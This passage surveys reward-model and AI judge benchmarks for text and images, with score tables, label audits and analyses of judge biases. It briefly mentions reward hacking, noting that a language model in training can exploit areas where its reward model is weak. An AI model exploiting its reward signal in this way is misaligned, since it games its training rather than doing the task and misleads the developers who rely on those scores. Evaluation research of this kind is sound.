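Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models to see what raises the score. Skywork's training data helped most with safety and focus, while the data behind Tulu 3, the institute's open language model, helped with factuality. Combining the two gave the best average for every starting model they tested with all three options. In mathematics, the starting model mattered more than the data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B reached 71.6%, slightly ahead of the best 70B model built on Llama, at 69.9%.

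A newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 in a comparison by *Skill-RM*, higher than several larger systems that reason or apply written criteria, such as RRM-32B (70.1) and a Qwen3-32B judge with automatically written criteria (82.3).

The leading model now depends on the subset. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a judge with learned criteria scores 81.9% on precise instructions, compared with 64.1% for a Skywork reward model. On safety, the judge scores 72.4% and the Skywork model, which was trained on safety preferences, scores 96.7%.

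*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher average. Giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash a written judging procedure for each subset raised its average from 68.3% to 86.8%. This average excludes ties, so it is not comparable with 84.1. Yue and colleagues used 100 labelled items from each subset to write the procedures. That left only 60 precise-instruction items for the test, so the 76.1% score on that subset has a margin of error of about 11 points. Some of the gain probably comes from learning which kinds of response are labelled correct. On safety, for instance, where a judge needs to know little more than that declining is always right, the score rose from 68.0% to 96.4%.

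The *RewardBench 2* entry in Stanford AIMS Lab's database of benchmark results covers 188 models and systems and marks the benchmark as not saturated, so models still have room to improve on it.

### Whether scores predict training outcomes

When Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench, they noted that its scores still needed to be linked to the results of training. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this link directly in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine popular reward models each score 16 responses by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and another of the 16 became the rejected one. Frick and colleagues then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models, casting 12,190 votes.

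Among these top reward models, the higher the RewardBench score, the worse the models trained with that reward model tended to be. The table shows the five for which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* lists a RewardBench score.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 1172 |
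| ArmoRM 8B | 90.8 | 1189 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1173 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.4 | 1200 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B before training) | – | 1178 |

The correlation across these five reward models is about −0.65. Five models are too few to establish a trend, especially when their RewardBench scores differ by less than four points and each Arena score has a margin of error of about nine. There is stronger evidence that a high RewardBench score did not guarantee any benefit, since training with three of the models, including the two with the highest RewardBench scores, left Llama no better than before.

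Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to predict such outcomes better. One part has 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that a program or answer key has marked right or wrong. The benchmark's scores correlated with the Arena results at 0.77, but with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The votes in the benchmark, the votes that measured success and most of the training prompts all came from Chatbot Arena, which makes a high correlation more likely.

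A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80, a finding that may be useful beyond this benchmark. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

### RewardBench 2 in best-of-N and in training

RewardBench 2 scores are good predictors of how well a reward model does at best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had an early version of Tulu 3 8B write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best response. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the picks was 0.87, and the factuality subset was the best single predictor. The correlation was high partly because the researchers tested reward models of widely varying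 quality and deliberately used a weak model to write the responses. Stronger models gave too many correct responses for the choice of reward model to matter much.

Using reward models in training gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same version of Tulu 3 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the reward model scores new responses as the language model learns. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

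| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately made bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

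The benchmark identifies bad reward models. Among the nine sound ones in the first row, however, scores span 19 points but the resulting trained models barely differ, and the correlation between score and outcome is about −0.26.

The three models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-N, but barely improved the language model. The one with the highest score raised it by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, but different developers trained them further in different ways, and even that difference seems to matter. The drop persisted when they repeated the runs with a different training setting. Still, the evidence for lineage rests on three reward models and one trained model. PPE, RM-Bench and the original RewardBench predicted the training results no better.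 Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own language model rather than use the reward model itself.

Another reason for the weak link is that a benchmark checks only which response scores highest, while training also uses the size of the reward. *RRC* (2026) compared two reward models built on the same 3B model and trained on the same preferences. The one that generates its judgement as text ranked responses much better than the one that outputs a number, but most of that advantage disappeared when the two models provided the rewards for training.

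### JETTS

A judge can also help a language model while it answers, without any training. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS to measure this in mathematics, coding and instruction following. It tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the outputs of eight language models.

In the simplest task, the judge picks one of ten responses from the same model. One of the ten is the model's default response, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next token. JETTS measures the judge's helpfulness as

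*h* = (*p*_judge − *p*_default) / (*p*_best − *p*_default),

where *p*_judge is the accuracy of the judge's picks, *p*_default that of the default responses and *p*_best that of a perfect judge. If the default responses are right 60% of the time, a perfect judge would reach 80% and the actual judge reaches 64%, then *h* is 0.2. A negative value means that the user would do better without the judge.

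The 8B and 70B versions of Skywork-Critic differ by only about four points on RewardBench. On JETTS they scored 0.039 and 0.177, so the 8B version captured much less of the possible gain. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the difference is small on RewardBench because judges can often identify the better response by its style.

Even the large judges had limited value. Most judges made coding results worse, and on two sets of mathematics problems no judge reliably beat a majority vote among the ten answers. In another task, where judges guided responses step by step as the model wrote them, the best judge scored 0.138, while a 7B reward model trained to assess individual steps of mathematical reasoning scored 0.195.

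In the last task, the judge wrote a critique and the language model revised its response. None of the judges tested made revision better than both keeping the default response and picking one of ten. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of the revisions and found that judges often praised a wrong answer for being easy to follow, or criticised the style of a correct answer until the model changed it to a wrong one.

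## Text answers about images: VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench

VL-RewardBench (2024) and Multimodal RewardBench (2025) test how well models judge which of two text answers to a question about an image is better. At release, the best judges got 67% of the pairs right on VL-RewardBench and 72% on Multimodal RewardBench. Small models trained as judges have since passed 80% on each. A high score does not prove that a judge used the image, because the wording alone often shows which answer people preferred.

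An image gives the judge more ways to fail, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* introduces a benchmark called M-JudgeBench. In one of its pairs, the image is a table of national accounts and the question asks for GDP at market prices. The correct answer is 863,000, and the other answer, 784,000, leaves out taxes and subsidies on products. A judge can misread the table (a failure of perception), not know that these items belong in the total (reasoning), or work out the right total and still prefer the wrong answer because of how it is written (comparison).

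### MLLM-as-a-Judge

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of judging answers about images: scoring a single response from 1 to 5, choosing the better of two or declaring a tie, and ranking a batch of responses. Six models wrote roughly 17,000 responses to 4,414 images with instructions from 14 datasets. Six of the researchers supplied the human judgements.

GPT-4V did best at all three tasks. Its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with human scores, and it agreed with people on 63.6% of pairs, or 77.3% with ties left out. Its rankings had an average edit distance of 0.36 from human rankings, where 0 means the same order. These measures use different scales, so they can't be used to tell which task suits judges best. People who reviewed GPT-4V's judgements agreed with 79.3% of its choices between pairs, 69.9% of its scores and 62.1% of its rankings, which is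 a more direct comparison. Rankings should get the least agreement, since a longer list gives more room for disagreement.

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4V without the image on a sample of 425 pairs. Excluding ties, it agreed with people 86.8% of the time with no image and 87.8% with a detailed written description in its place. When it scored single answers, the description raised its correlation with human scores from 0.30 to 0.44. The image therefore seemed to matter for scoring a single answer but hardly at all for choosing between two.

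### How VL-RewardBench selects hard pairs

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, wanted pairs that would challenge strong judges. Their benchmark has 1,250 pairs in three parts:

- **General** (183 pairs) has open-ended requests about images, partly from people who tried models in online demos.
- **Hallucination** (749 pairs) tests whether the judge notices claims that the image does not support.
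- **Reasoning** (318 pairs) uses exam questions from MMMU-Pro and geometry and other maths problems from MathVerse.

The general and hallucination pairs come from existing preference datasets. Four 7-billion-parameter vision-language models judged each candidate pair three times, with the responses in random order. Li, Wei and colleagues kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong by majority vote. They then checked these by hand and dropped pairs with wrong labels, unclear images or responses that differed only in style, which left 932 pairs.

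A manual check is essential after a filter like this, because a mislabelled pair also looks like one that every judge gets wrong. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, still found many wrong labels and corrected them before using the benchmark. In one pair, the picture clearly shows far more than 27 flags, but the label favours an answer that counts 27 over one that says there are too many to count.

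For the reasoning part, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the responses, and the two responses in each pair differ in length by less than 10%. GPT-4o proposed the labels, and people checked them against the answer key. If both responses were correct, the one with more complete and logical reasoning was labeled better.

Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that judges struggle more with perception than with reasoning. Error rates were above 67% when judges had to tell whether an object was present or recognise it, compared with an average of 41.8% on the reasoning pairs. But they had used small models to select general and hallucination pairs that models misjudge, and had not filtered the reasoning pairs this way. The perception errors come from those selected pairs. On random pairs with the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models scored above 95%. The gap may therefore reflect how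 the pairs were selected more than a weakness in perception.

The benchmark takes the majority of five verdicts per pair, with the order of the responses shuffled each time. Extra votes raised GPT-4o's score slightly but lowered the scores of Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B by 1.7 and 2.6 points. A likely reason is that voting amplifies whichever way a judge leans on a pair. If the verdicts are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time when each verdict has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time when each has a 40% chance.

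VL-RewardBench reports two averages. If part *i* has *n*ᵢ pairs and the judge's accuracy on it is *a*ᵢ, then

overall accuracy = Σ *n*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ,

macro average = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃)/3.

Hallucination pairs carry 60% of the weight in overall accuracy. The macro average gives each part equal weight, so one general pair counts about four times as much as one hallucination pair. Judges with similar overall accuracy can therefore have different macro averages. In *Learning What Matters* (2026), the reward models VL-MDR and Skywork-VL-Reward have almost the same overall accuracy, 73.1% and 73.0%, but macro averages of 71.8% and 68.8%. Skywork-VL-Reward is more accurate on hallucination pairs and less accurate on the other two parts.

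### Multimodal RewardBench and its labels

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers more kinds of task, with 5,211 pairs in six domains. The table splits reasoning and safety into two parts each.

| Domain | Pairs | Chosen and rejected responses | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | Correct and incorrect long answers | Experts |
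| General preference | 654 | Better and worse answers, both correct or both incorrect | Experts |
| Knowledge | 630 | Correct and incorrect answers to exam questions | Answer key, then experts |
| Reasoning: maths | 514 | Correct and incorrect solutions | Answer key, then experts |
| Reasoning: coding | 582 | Correct and incorrect code for a chart, equation or table | Existing solutions and an automatic comparison |
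| Safety: bias | 508 | "Unclear" and an unfounded guess about a person | Fixed rule |
| Safety: toxicity | 500 | Right and wrong verdicts on whether a meme is hateful | Existing labels |
| Visual questions | 1,200 | Right and wrong short answers | Answer key |

The experts included specialists in each of the 30 exam subjects, who were paid $250 an hour, and three experts assessed each item. For knowledge and maths, they checked whether the response with the correct final answer also reasoned correctly, and about 40% of the remaining items failed this check. Expert judgement supports 2,421 pairs, or 46% of the benchmark, and the rest rely on existing labels and rules.

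The bias pairs are a poor test of judgement. They show a person and ask, for example, whether the person is rich or poor, and the right response is always "unclear". A judge that favours cautious answers, or answers of a certain length, can score close to 100%, and one with the opposite preference can score close to zero.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built reward models by adding a small scoring layer to unchanged Qwen3-VL models and training the layer to score real captions above copies with altered details. The 2B version got 99.8% of the bias pairs right and the 8B version got 18.7%, a difference they attribute to response length. The 8B version did better on the five categories they consider informative (65.8% against 60.2%), but its overall score was five points lower.

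Judging responses to the visual questions is close to ordinary question answering. When the two responses are just "3" and "4", the judge has to count the objects itself, and neither response has any style or reasoning that could mislead it.

### Scores at release and in 2026

The table shows some of the original results. Multimodal RewardBench shows each pair only once, in a random order.

| Judge | VL: general | VL: hallucination | VL: reasoning | VL: overall | VL: macro | Multimodal RewardBench |
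|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 67.2% | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 62.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 42.6% | 57.3% | 61.7% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6% | 19.1% | 51.1% | 28.3% | 33.9% | – |

Claude tied for first place on Multimodal RewardBench but did no better than Llama on VL-RewardBench. Qwen2-VL-7B scored far below 50% on hallucination because it was one of the four models in the filter.

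Small models trained as judges now do much better. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports 75.2% on VL-RewardBench and 85.6% on Multimodal RewardBench for Proxy-GRM, which writes its own criteria before judging. The M-JudgeBench paper reports 81.6% on VL-RewardBench for a 7B UnifiedReward model trained further on public preference data. Among general open models, Molmo2-8B reaches a macro average of 68.4% on the same benchmark in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), above the 62.4% originally reported for GPT-4o.

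These scores should be interpreted with some care. Like RewardBench, VL-RewardBench overlaps with common training data, since many of its hallucination pairs come from POVID and RLAIF-V. The M-JudgeBench researchers removed the overlapping questions before training. The released benchmarks are also slightly smaller than the originals, with 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench and 4,711 in Multimodal RewardBench, according to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026). The released Multimodal RewardBench omits the hard toxicity pairs because of a restrictive licence, and without them GPT-4o's original score rises from 71.5% to 72.8%.

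The set-up affects scores even more. In *MSRL* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B has a macro average of 51.7% on VL-RewardBench, which corresponds to an overall accuracy of about 53%. The M-JudgeBench paper reports 63.9% for the same model. A difference of a few points between papers is therefore weak evidence of which judge is better.

Evidence that the scores predict usefulness is mixed. Li, Wei and colleagues had six judges pick the best of eight answers to MMMU-Pro questions. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the improvement from this best-of-N selection. But with only six judges, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.91 runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. Some of VL-RewardBench's questions also come from MMMU-Pro, which makes a high correlation more likely.

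Li, Fan and colleagues found no such link among their small reward models. They retrained one on verified right and wrong outputs from the models whose answers it would be choosing. It scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two earlier versions. But the share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower among those it selected than among the models' default captions. The earlier versions brought no improvement.

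### Judging without looking at the image

*MJ1* (2026) uses the term "visual grounding failure" for a judge that scores above chance while ignoring the image. Zou and colleagues give the example of a question about the name of a park. Answer A says the image does not show the name. Answer B gives a name and says it is inscribed on a bench. The photograph shows a bench but no such inscription.

A text-only judge would choose B because it answers the question and cites evidence, while A looks like a failure to answer. A judge with the image can see that the evidence is false and should choose A. The vision-language judge in the example had the image and still chose B. When Zou and colleagues asked the same model directly for the park's name, it replied that the image did not show it. The model therefore perceived the image well enough but failed when comparing the two responses.

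To test how common this is, Zou and colleagues ran six judges with and without the image and measured the change in accuracy. Without the image, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 1.0 point on the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs and by 3.2 points on VL-RewardBench. The largest drop was 4.0 points, and two judges did slightly better without the image on MLLM-as-a-Judge. This measure shows only the net effect. If the image corrected ten verdicts in a hundred and spoiled nine, accuracy would change by only one point, even though the judge had used the image.

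Their second measure shows what judges rely on instead. GPT-4o, without the image, decided which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed, whether or not it was true. Its choices matched those of people on more than 90% of a sample. Zou and colleagues then defined informativeness bias as

*IB* = *A*₁ − *A*₂,

where *A*₁ is the judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer and *A*₂ its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one.

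On the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, GPT-4o scored 85.3% when people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one, a bias of 59 points. It chose the more informative answer in 73.7% of the pairs where people preferred the other. The bias was 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.5 for Phi-4-multimodal, the least biased judge.

This weakness is hard to see in the overall score because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs. A rule that always chose the more informative answer, without using the image, would score 68%, slightly more than GPT-4o's 66.5%. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, GPT-4o's accuracy would fall to about 56%.

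Length explains only part of the bias. Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordy phrasing that added no information, until the lengths nearly matched. This reduced GPT-4o's bias from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Style bias in text has a similar effect, but with images the more attractive answer often makes claims that the judge could check against the image.

Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrections into one reference answer and compare the original answers with it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.8%, though it still judged correctly only 45.3% of the pairs in which the less informative answer was better. When the judge wrote its own answer first, without using the two candidates, its accuracy fell to 65.1% because it rejected true details that its own answer had left out.

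Newer judges may make better use of images. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, edited images so that a false claim in written reasoning became true, then measured how often the judge's verdict changed. They subtracted the rate at which it changed after a harmless re-encoding of the image. A low score can mean that the judge ignored the image or that it failed to notice the edit.

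They therefore added a test that keeps the original image and has the judge score a correct line of reasoning and the same reasoning with one error about the image. A judge that cannot see the image should score the correct version higher at most half the time. Llama 3.2 Vision passed this test on each of 22 science questions, although its result on the edited images was zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, averaged 87% on the test with original images and 0.70 on the edited ones, compared with 65% and 0.43 for GPT-4o. These tests change only one claim in the text, so they do not show whether Gemini would score a wrong answer higher if it were more informative than the correct one.

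One precaution is to use questions that need the image. *VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which tests judges mainly on individual steps of reasoning, excludes every question that Qwen2-VL-7B could answer without the image. A judge may still not need the image, however, if it can tell from the responses alone which one is wrong.

### M-JudgeBench

Most image benchmarks group their pairs by topic, but M-JudgeBench groups its 3,712 pairs by the ability they test: comparing chains of reasoning (1,364 pairs), avoiding length bias (1,610) and finding errors in the reasoning behind a correct answer (738). In the first two groups, each pair contains a correct and an incorrect response to a question with a known answer. For the third, a language model inserted a small error into a correct response without changing its final answer.

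| Pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 with thinking | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chains, same model | 73.6% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 57.7% |
| Short chains, different models | 87.2% | 67.7% | 63.6% | 80.8% |
| Long chains, same model | 70.0% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.8% |
| Long chains, different models | 72.5% | 62.6% | 57.4% | 61.9% |
| Correct short chain, wrong long chain | 61.2% | 47.4% | 60.6% | 65.2% |
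| Correct long chain, wrong short chain | 74.5% | 72.0% | 52.6% | 52.0% |
| Correct bare answer, wrong chain | 23.3% | 20.6% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| Planted visual error | 99.2% | 96.8% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Planted logical error | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 95.4% |
| Planted slip, such as a misspelling | 92.5% | 82.1% | 70.2% | 76.6% |
| **All pairs** | 64.8% | 56.6% | 49.6% | 50.8% |

The extra difficulty of comparing two responses from the same model appears mainly with short chains. Judges also differ in whether their length bias favors long or short chains. GPT-5 did 25 points better when the correct chain was the long one, while Qwen3-VL-8B did 13 points better when it was the short one.

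The hardest pairs combine a correct answer given without reasoning, such as "Final Answer: 6", with a wrong answer that includes full reasoning. They come from questions on which none of the models that wrote the responses produced a correct chain of reasoning, so the judge often cannot work out the answer either. Guessing would get half of these pairs right, but GPT-4o gets only 4.4%, which shows a strong preference for answers with reasoning. When a judge cannot tell which answer is correct, a worked solution is usually more trustworthy than an unexplained answer, so this preference is not simply a bias towards length.

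These pairs also have a large effect on the overall score. The published percentages imply 960 of them, about a quarter of the benchmark. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 79%, GPT-5 69% and GPT-4o 65%. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, an older model that scores close to chance on most tasks, would score 49%. With them included, it is only four points behind GPT-4o.

Judges may have scored high on planted visual errors without checking the image. In one example, the image is a family tree of an inherited disease, and the planted error turns an affected daughter into a son. The rest of the response still calls the same person female, so a judge could find the contradiction from the text alone.

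## Generated and edited images: Multimodal RewardBench 2

Multimodal RewardBench 2 tests how well judges compare responses that contain generated or edited images. In the original tests, GPT-5 averaged 72.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 76.3%, while human annotators agreed with one another more than 95% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the gap between judges and people because the benchmark keeps only pairs on which annotators mostly agreed.

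Preferences between images are harder to label than preferences between answers because there is rarely a correct answer to check against. One picture may follow the prompt more exactly, while another looks better or spells the words on a sign correctly, and people weigh these qualities differently. In one editing pair, the annotators preferred an image with mistakes in its small text to one that left out important text. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that the two images in an ordinary preference pair often differ in style, defects and faithfulness to the prompt all at once. The label does not show which of these differences led to the preference.

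### Earlier attempts: MJ-Bench and GenAI-Bench

One way round this problem is to use pairs in which one image is better for a reason that people can check. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-Bench*, did this for three qualities:

- **Alignment** pairs come from public datasets. The rejected image gets an object, attribute, action, position or number wrong.
- **Safety** pairs include images made from a toxic prompt and from the same prompt without its one or two most toxic words.
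- **Quality** pairs set a normal picture against a blurred copy, or against one in which a model has redrawn a hand, face or limb badly.

A fourth part tests for bias. The judge rates how likely the person shown is to have a certain occupation, and the rating should stay the same when the person's age, race or gender changes. No image in this part counts as better than another.

GPT-4o got 97.6% of the quality pairs right but only 61.5% of the alignment pairs. It got 35.3% of the safety pairs right, and all of its errors there were ties, in which it gave both images the same rating.

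How ties are counted can reverse a ranking of judges. Chen and colleagues used six judges to train copies of an image generator. One judge, HPS v2.1, a small scoring model trained on human preferences, had the lowest alignment accuracy of the six when ties counted as errors (47.3%) and the highest when ties were excluded (70.1%). People ranked the images from the generator trained with HPS v2.1 best for alignment, so accuracy without ties was the better predictor in this case.

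GenAI-Bench uses public votes instead. For *GenAI Arena*, Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024) ran a website where visitors entered a prompt and compared the results from two anonymous models. They collected over 9,000 votes on generated images, edited images and videos, and released a cleaned set as GenAI-Bench. Voters had four options (either result, a tie or "both are bad"), so a judge that picks at random scores 25%. GPT-4o's average of 49.2% is therefore well above chance, and it isn't comparable with scores on benchmarks that have only two options.

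Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, found wrong labels and mismatched images in GenAI-Bench. They had three experts relabel the image-generation pairs that had a clear winner, and kept only the pairs where all three agreed with the original label. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 74.2% after this filtering. Some of this rise must come from removing pairs that were hard to judge rather than faulty ones.

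### How Multimodal RewardBench 2 chooses its pairs

Hu and colleagues collected responses from 23 models and agents to prompts from 21 source tasks. The agents are language models that can run code and call image tools. The benchmark has four parts with 1,000 pairs each:

| Task | What the judge compares |
|---|---|
| Text-to-image | Two images generated from the same prompt |
| Image editing | Two edits of the same one to three input images |
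| Interleaved generation | Two responses that mix text and images, such as illustrated stories |
| Reasoning with images | Two worked answers to a visual problem, with or without images in the working |

For the first three tasks, a filter removes easy pairs before people see them:

1. Nine judges, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5, compare the two responses.
2. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, which gives 18 verdicts.
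3. If at least 90% of the verdicts favour the same response, the pair is dropped. Since 90% of 18 is 16.2, this takes 17 verdicts.
4. The remaining pairs go to human annotators.

The 17-vote threshold probably kept some easy pairs in the benchmark because some of the nine judges are weak. A judge that always picks the first response casts one vote for each response, so two such judges would stop any pair from reaching 17 votes, however obvious the better response. Two of the nine, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, score close to 50% on the finished benchmark.

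The filter also does not depend on which response is right, so it drops pairs on which nearly all the judges make the same mistake. In a check on about 400 pairs, the judges' consensus contradicted the human preference in 10.5% of the pairs that the filter would drop. Some of these disagreements may be due to doubtful human labels, but others are presumably errors that the judges share.

Three professional annotators, paid $85 an hour, then compared each remaining pair without knowing which models had made the responses. Hu and colleagues removed a pair if

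- the highest and lowest of the three ratings differed by more than 4 points,
- the average rating fell between 3.0 and 4.0, or
- the majority vote was a tie.

This left 3,000 of about 5,900 pairs. Hu and colleagues describe a seven-point rating scale, but the annotation form listed six choices, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". The range from 3.0 to 4.0 is also centred on the middle of a six-point scale. On a six-point scale, the first rule removes a pair only when one annotator rates A significantly better and another rates B significantly better.

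### What the human agreement measures

The annotators agreed 95.6% of the time on the pairs that were kept, excluding ties. This figure is a poor guide to how often people agree on images in general, because disagreement was one of the reasons for removing a pair.

If each annotator independently picked the better image 80% of the time, two annotators would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, and all three would agree on 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52%. Keeping only the unanimous pairs would raise the measured agreement to 100% without making the annotators more reliable. A fourth annotator with the same accuracy would match the labels on only about 79% of those pairs.

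Real pairs differ in difficulty, and the second stage of selection tends to keep the clearer ones, so a new annotator would probably score above 79% on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The gap between people and judges therefore applies to pairs that people find clear. Its exact size is unknown even for those, because the published human accuracy comes from the same people who supplied the labels. Selection also widens the gap, since the first stage removes pairs that are easy for judges and the second removes pairs that are hard for people.

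### Pairs for reasoning with images

The reasoning problems have known answers, so Hu and colleagues built these pairs without the nine-judge filter. Three annotators assessed the reasoning in each response separately. The chosen response has the correct answer, and none of the three found major errors in its reasoning. In 676 pairs, the rejected response has a wrong answer. In the other 324, it has the correct answer, but all three found major errors in its reasoning.

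### Scores by task

The table shows some of the original results and those of *MJ1*, a judge trained later. Judges see each pair in both orders, and each order counts separately, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
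| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| MJ1 | 80.2% | 78.1% | 73.5% | 76.4% | 77.0% |

GPT-4o, which researchers have often used to grade image models, scored barely above chance on the reasoning task. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 comes mostly from reasoning, where it was 9.3 points ahead. On the other three tasks it led by an average of 2.3 points, and GPT-5 was at a slight disadvantage there because it was one of the judges in the filter.

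Judges did best on tasks where errors are easy to check. Gemini 3 Pro scored 84.6% on edits that add a lot of text, such as turning a photograph into a poster, but only 68.5% on edits that combine several input images.

Taking a majority vote over nine verdicts from the same judge improved GPT and Gemini models by about one point and Qwen3-VL models not at all, so most of the errors are not random.

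### Why older image scorers fail

Developers often train image generators with small scoring models instead of general judges. Many of these scorers build on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. On the text-to-image pairs, plain CLIPScore got 51.0% right. ImageReward (54.0%), HPSv2 (54.7%) and PickScore (58.6%), which were trained on human preferences, did better. HPSv3, a newer scorer built on a 7B vision-language model, reached 60.2%.

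Hu and colleagues suggest that the older scorers judge newer images poorly because they were trained on images from earlier generators. Results from Kan and colleagues support this. HPSv2 (68.8%) and PickScore (70.0%) both beat GPT-5.4 (64.2%) on GenAI-Bench, whose images come from older models, but trailed it by about 10 points or more on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The two scorers still led on GenAI-Bench after the expert relabelling, so faulty labels do not explain their lead.

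Many scorers are also poor at recognizing what an image shows. Su and colleagues gave scorers a single image with a correct and an incorrect caption, so that differences in beauty between images could not affect the choice. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 performed close to chance on spatial relations, such as whether one object is above another.

Training on preferences can even damage this ability. The model underlying HPSv3 chose the right caption 89.4% of the time before preference training and 76.5% after, while its accuracy on a set of ordinary image preferences rose from 56.6% to 66.8%. Su and colleagues reduced the damage in a 2B model by mixing caption pairs into the training data.

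### Two responses from the same model

In the three generation tasks, more than half of the pairs contain two responses from the same model. Judges scored lower on these pairs than on pairs from different models. On text-to-image generation, Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.4% on same-model pairs and 79.7% on different-model pairs. Among the leading judges, GPT-5 had the largest gap, 12.7 points on interleaved generation.

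Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to larger differences in quality between models. As in RewardBench, a judge could also score higher by recognising a strong model's style, because annotators preferred images by GPT-Image-1 in 60.4% of comparisons and images by FLUX in only 36.8%. In reasoning, the gap mostly disappeared, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored five points higher on pairs from the same model.

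### Preference for answers that contain images

In 297 reasoning pairs, one response includes images, such as an enlarged detail or a sketch, and the other contains only text. Most judges strongly favoured the response with images, whether or not it was right. The table combines the published results for wrong answers and wrong reasoning, weighted by the number of pairs.

| Judge | Correct when the better response has images | Correct when the better response is text only | Gap |
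|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 12.4% | 72.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 18.3% | 62.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 88.2% | 38.9% | 49.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 77.1% | 41.1% | 36.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 52.9% | 27.7 points |
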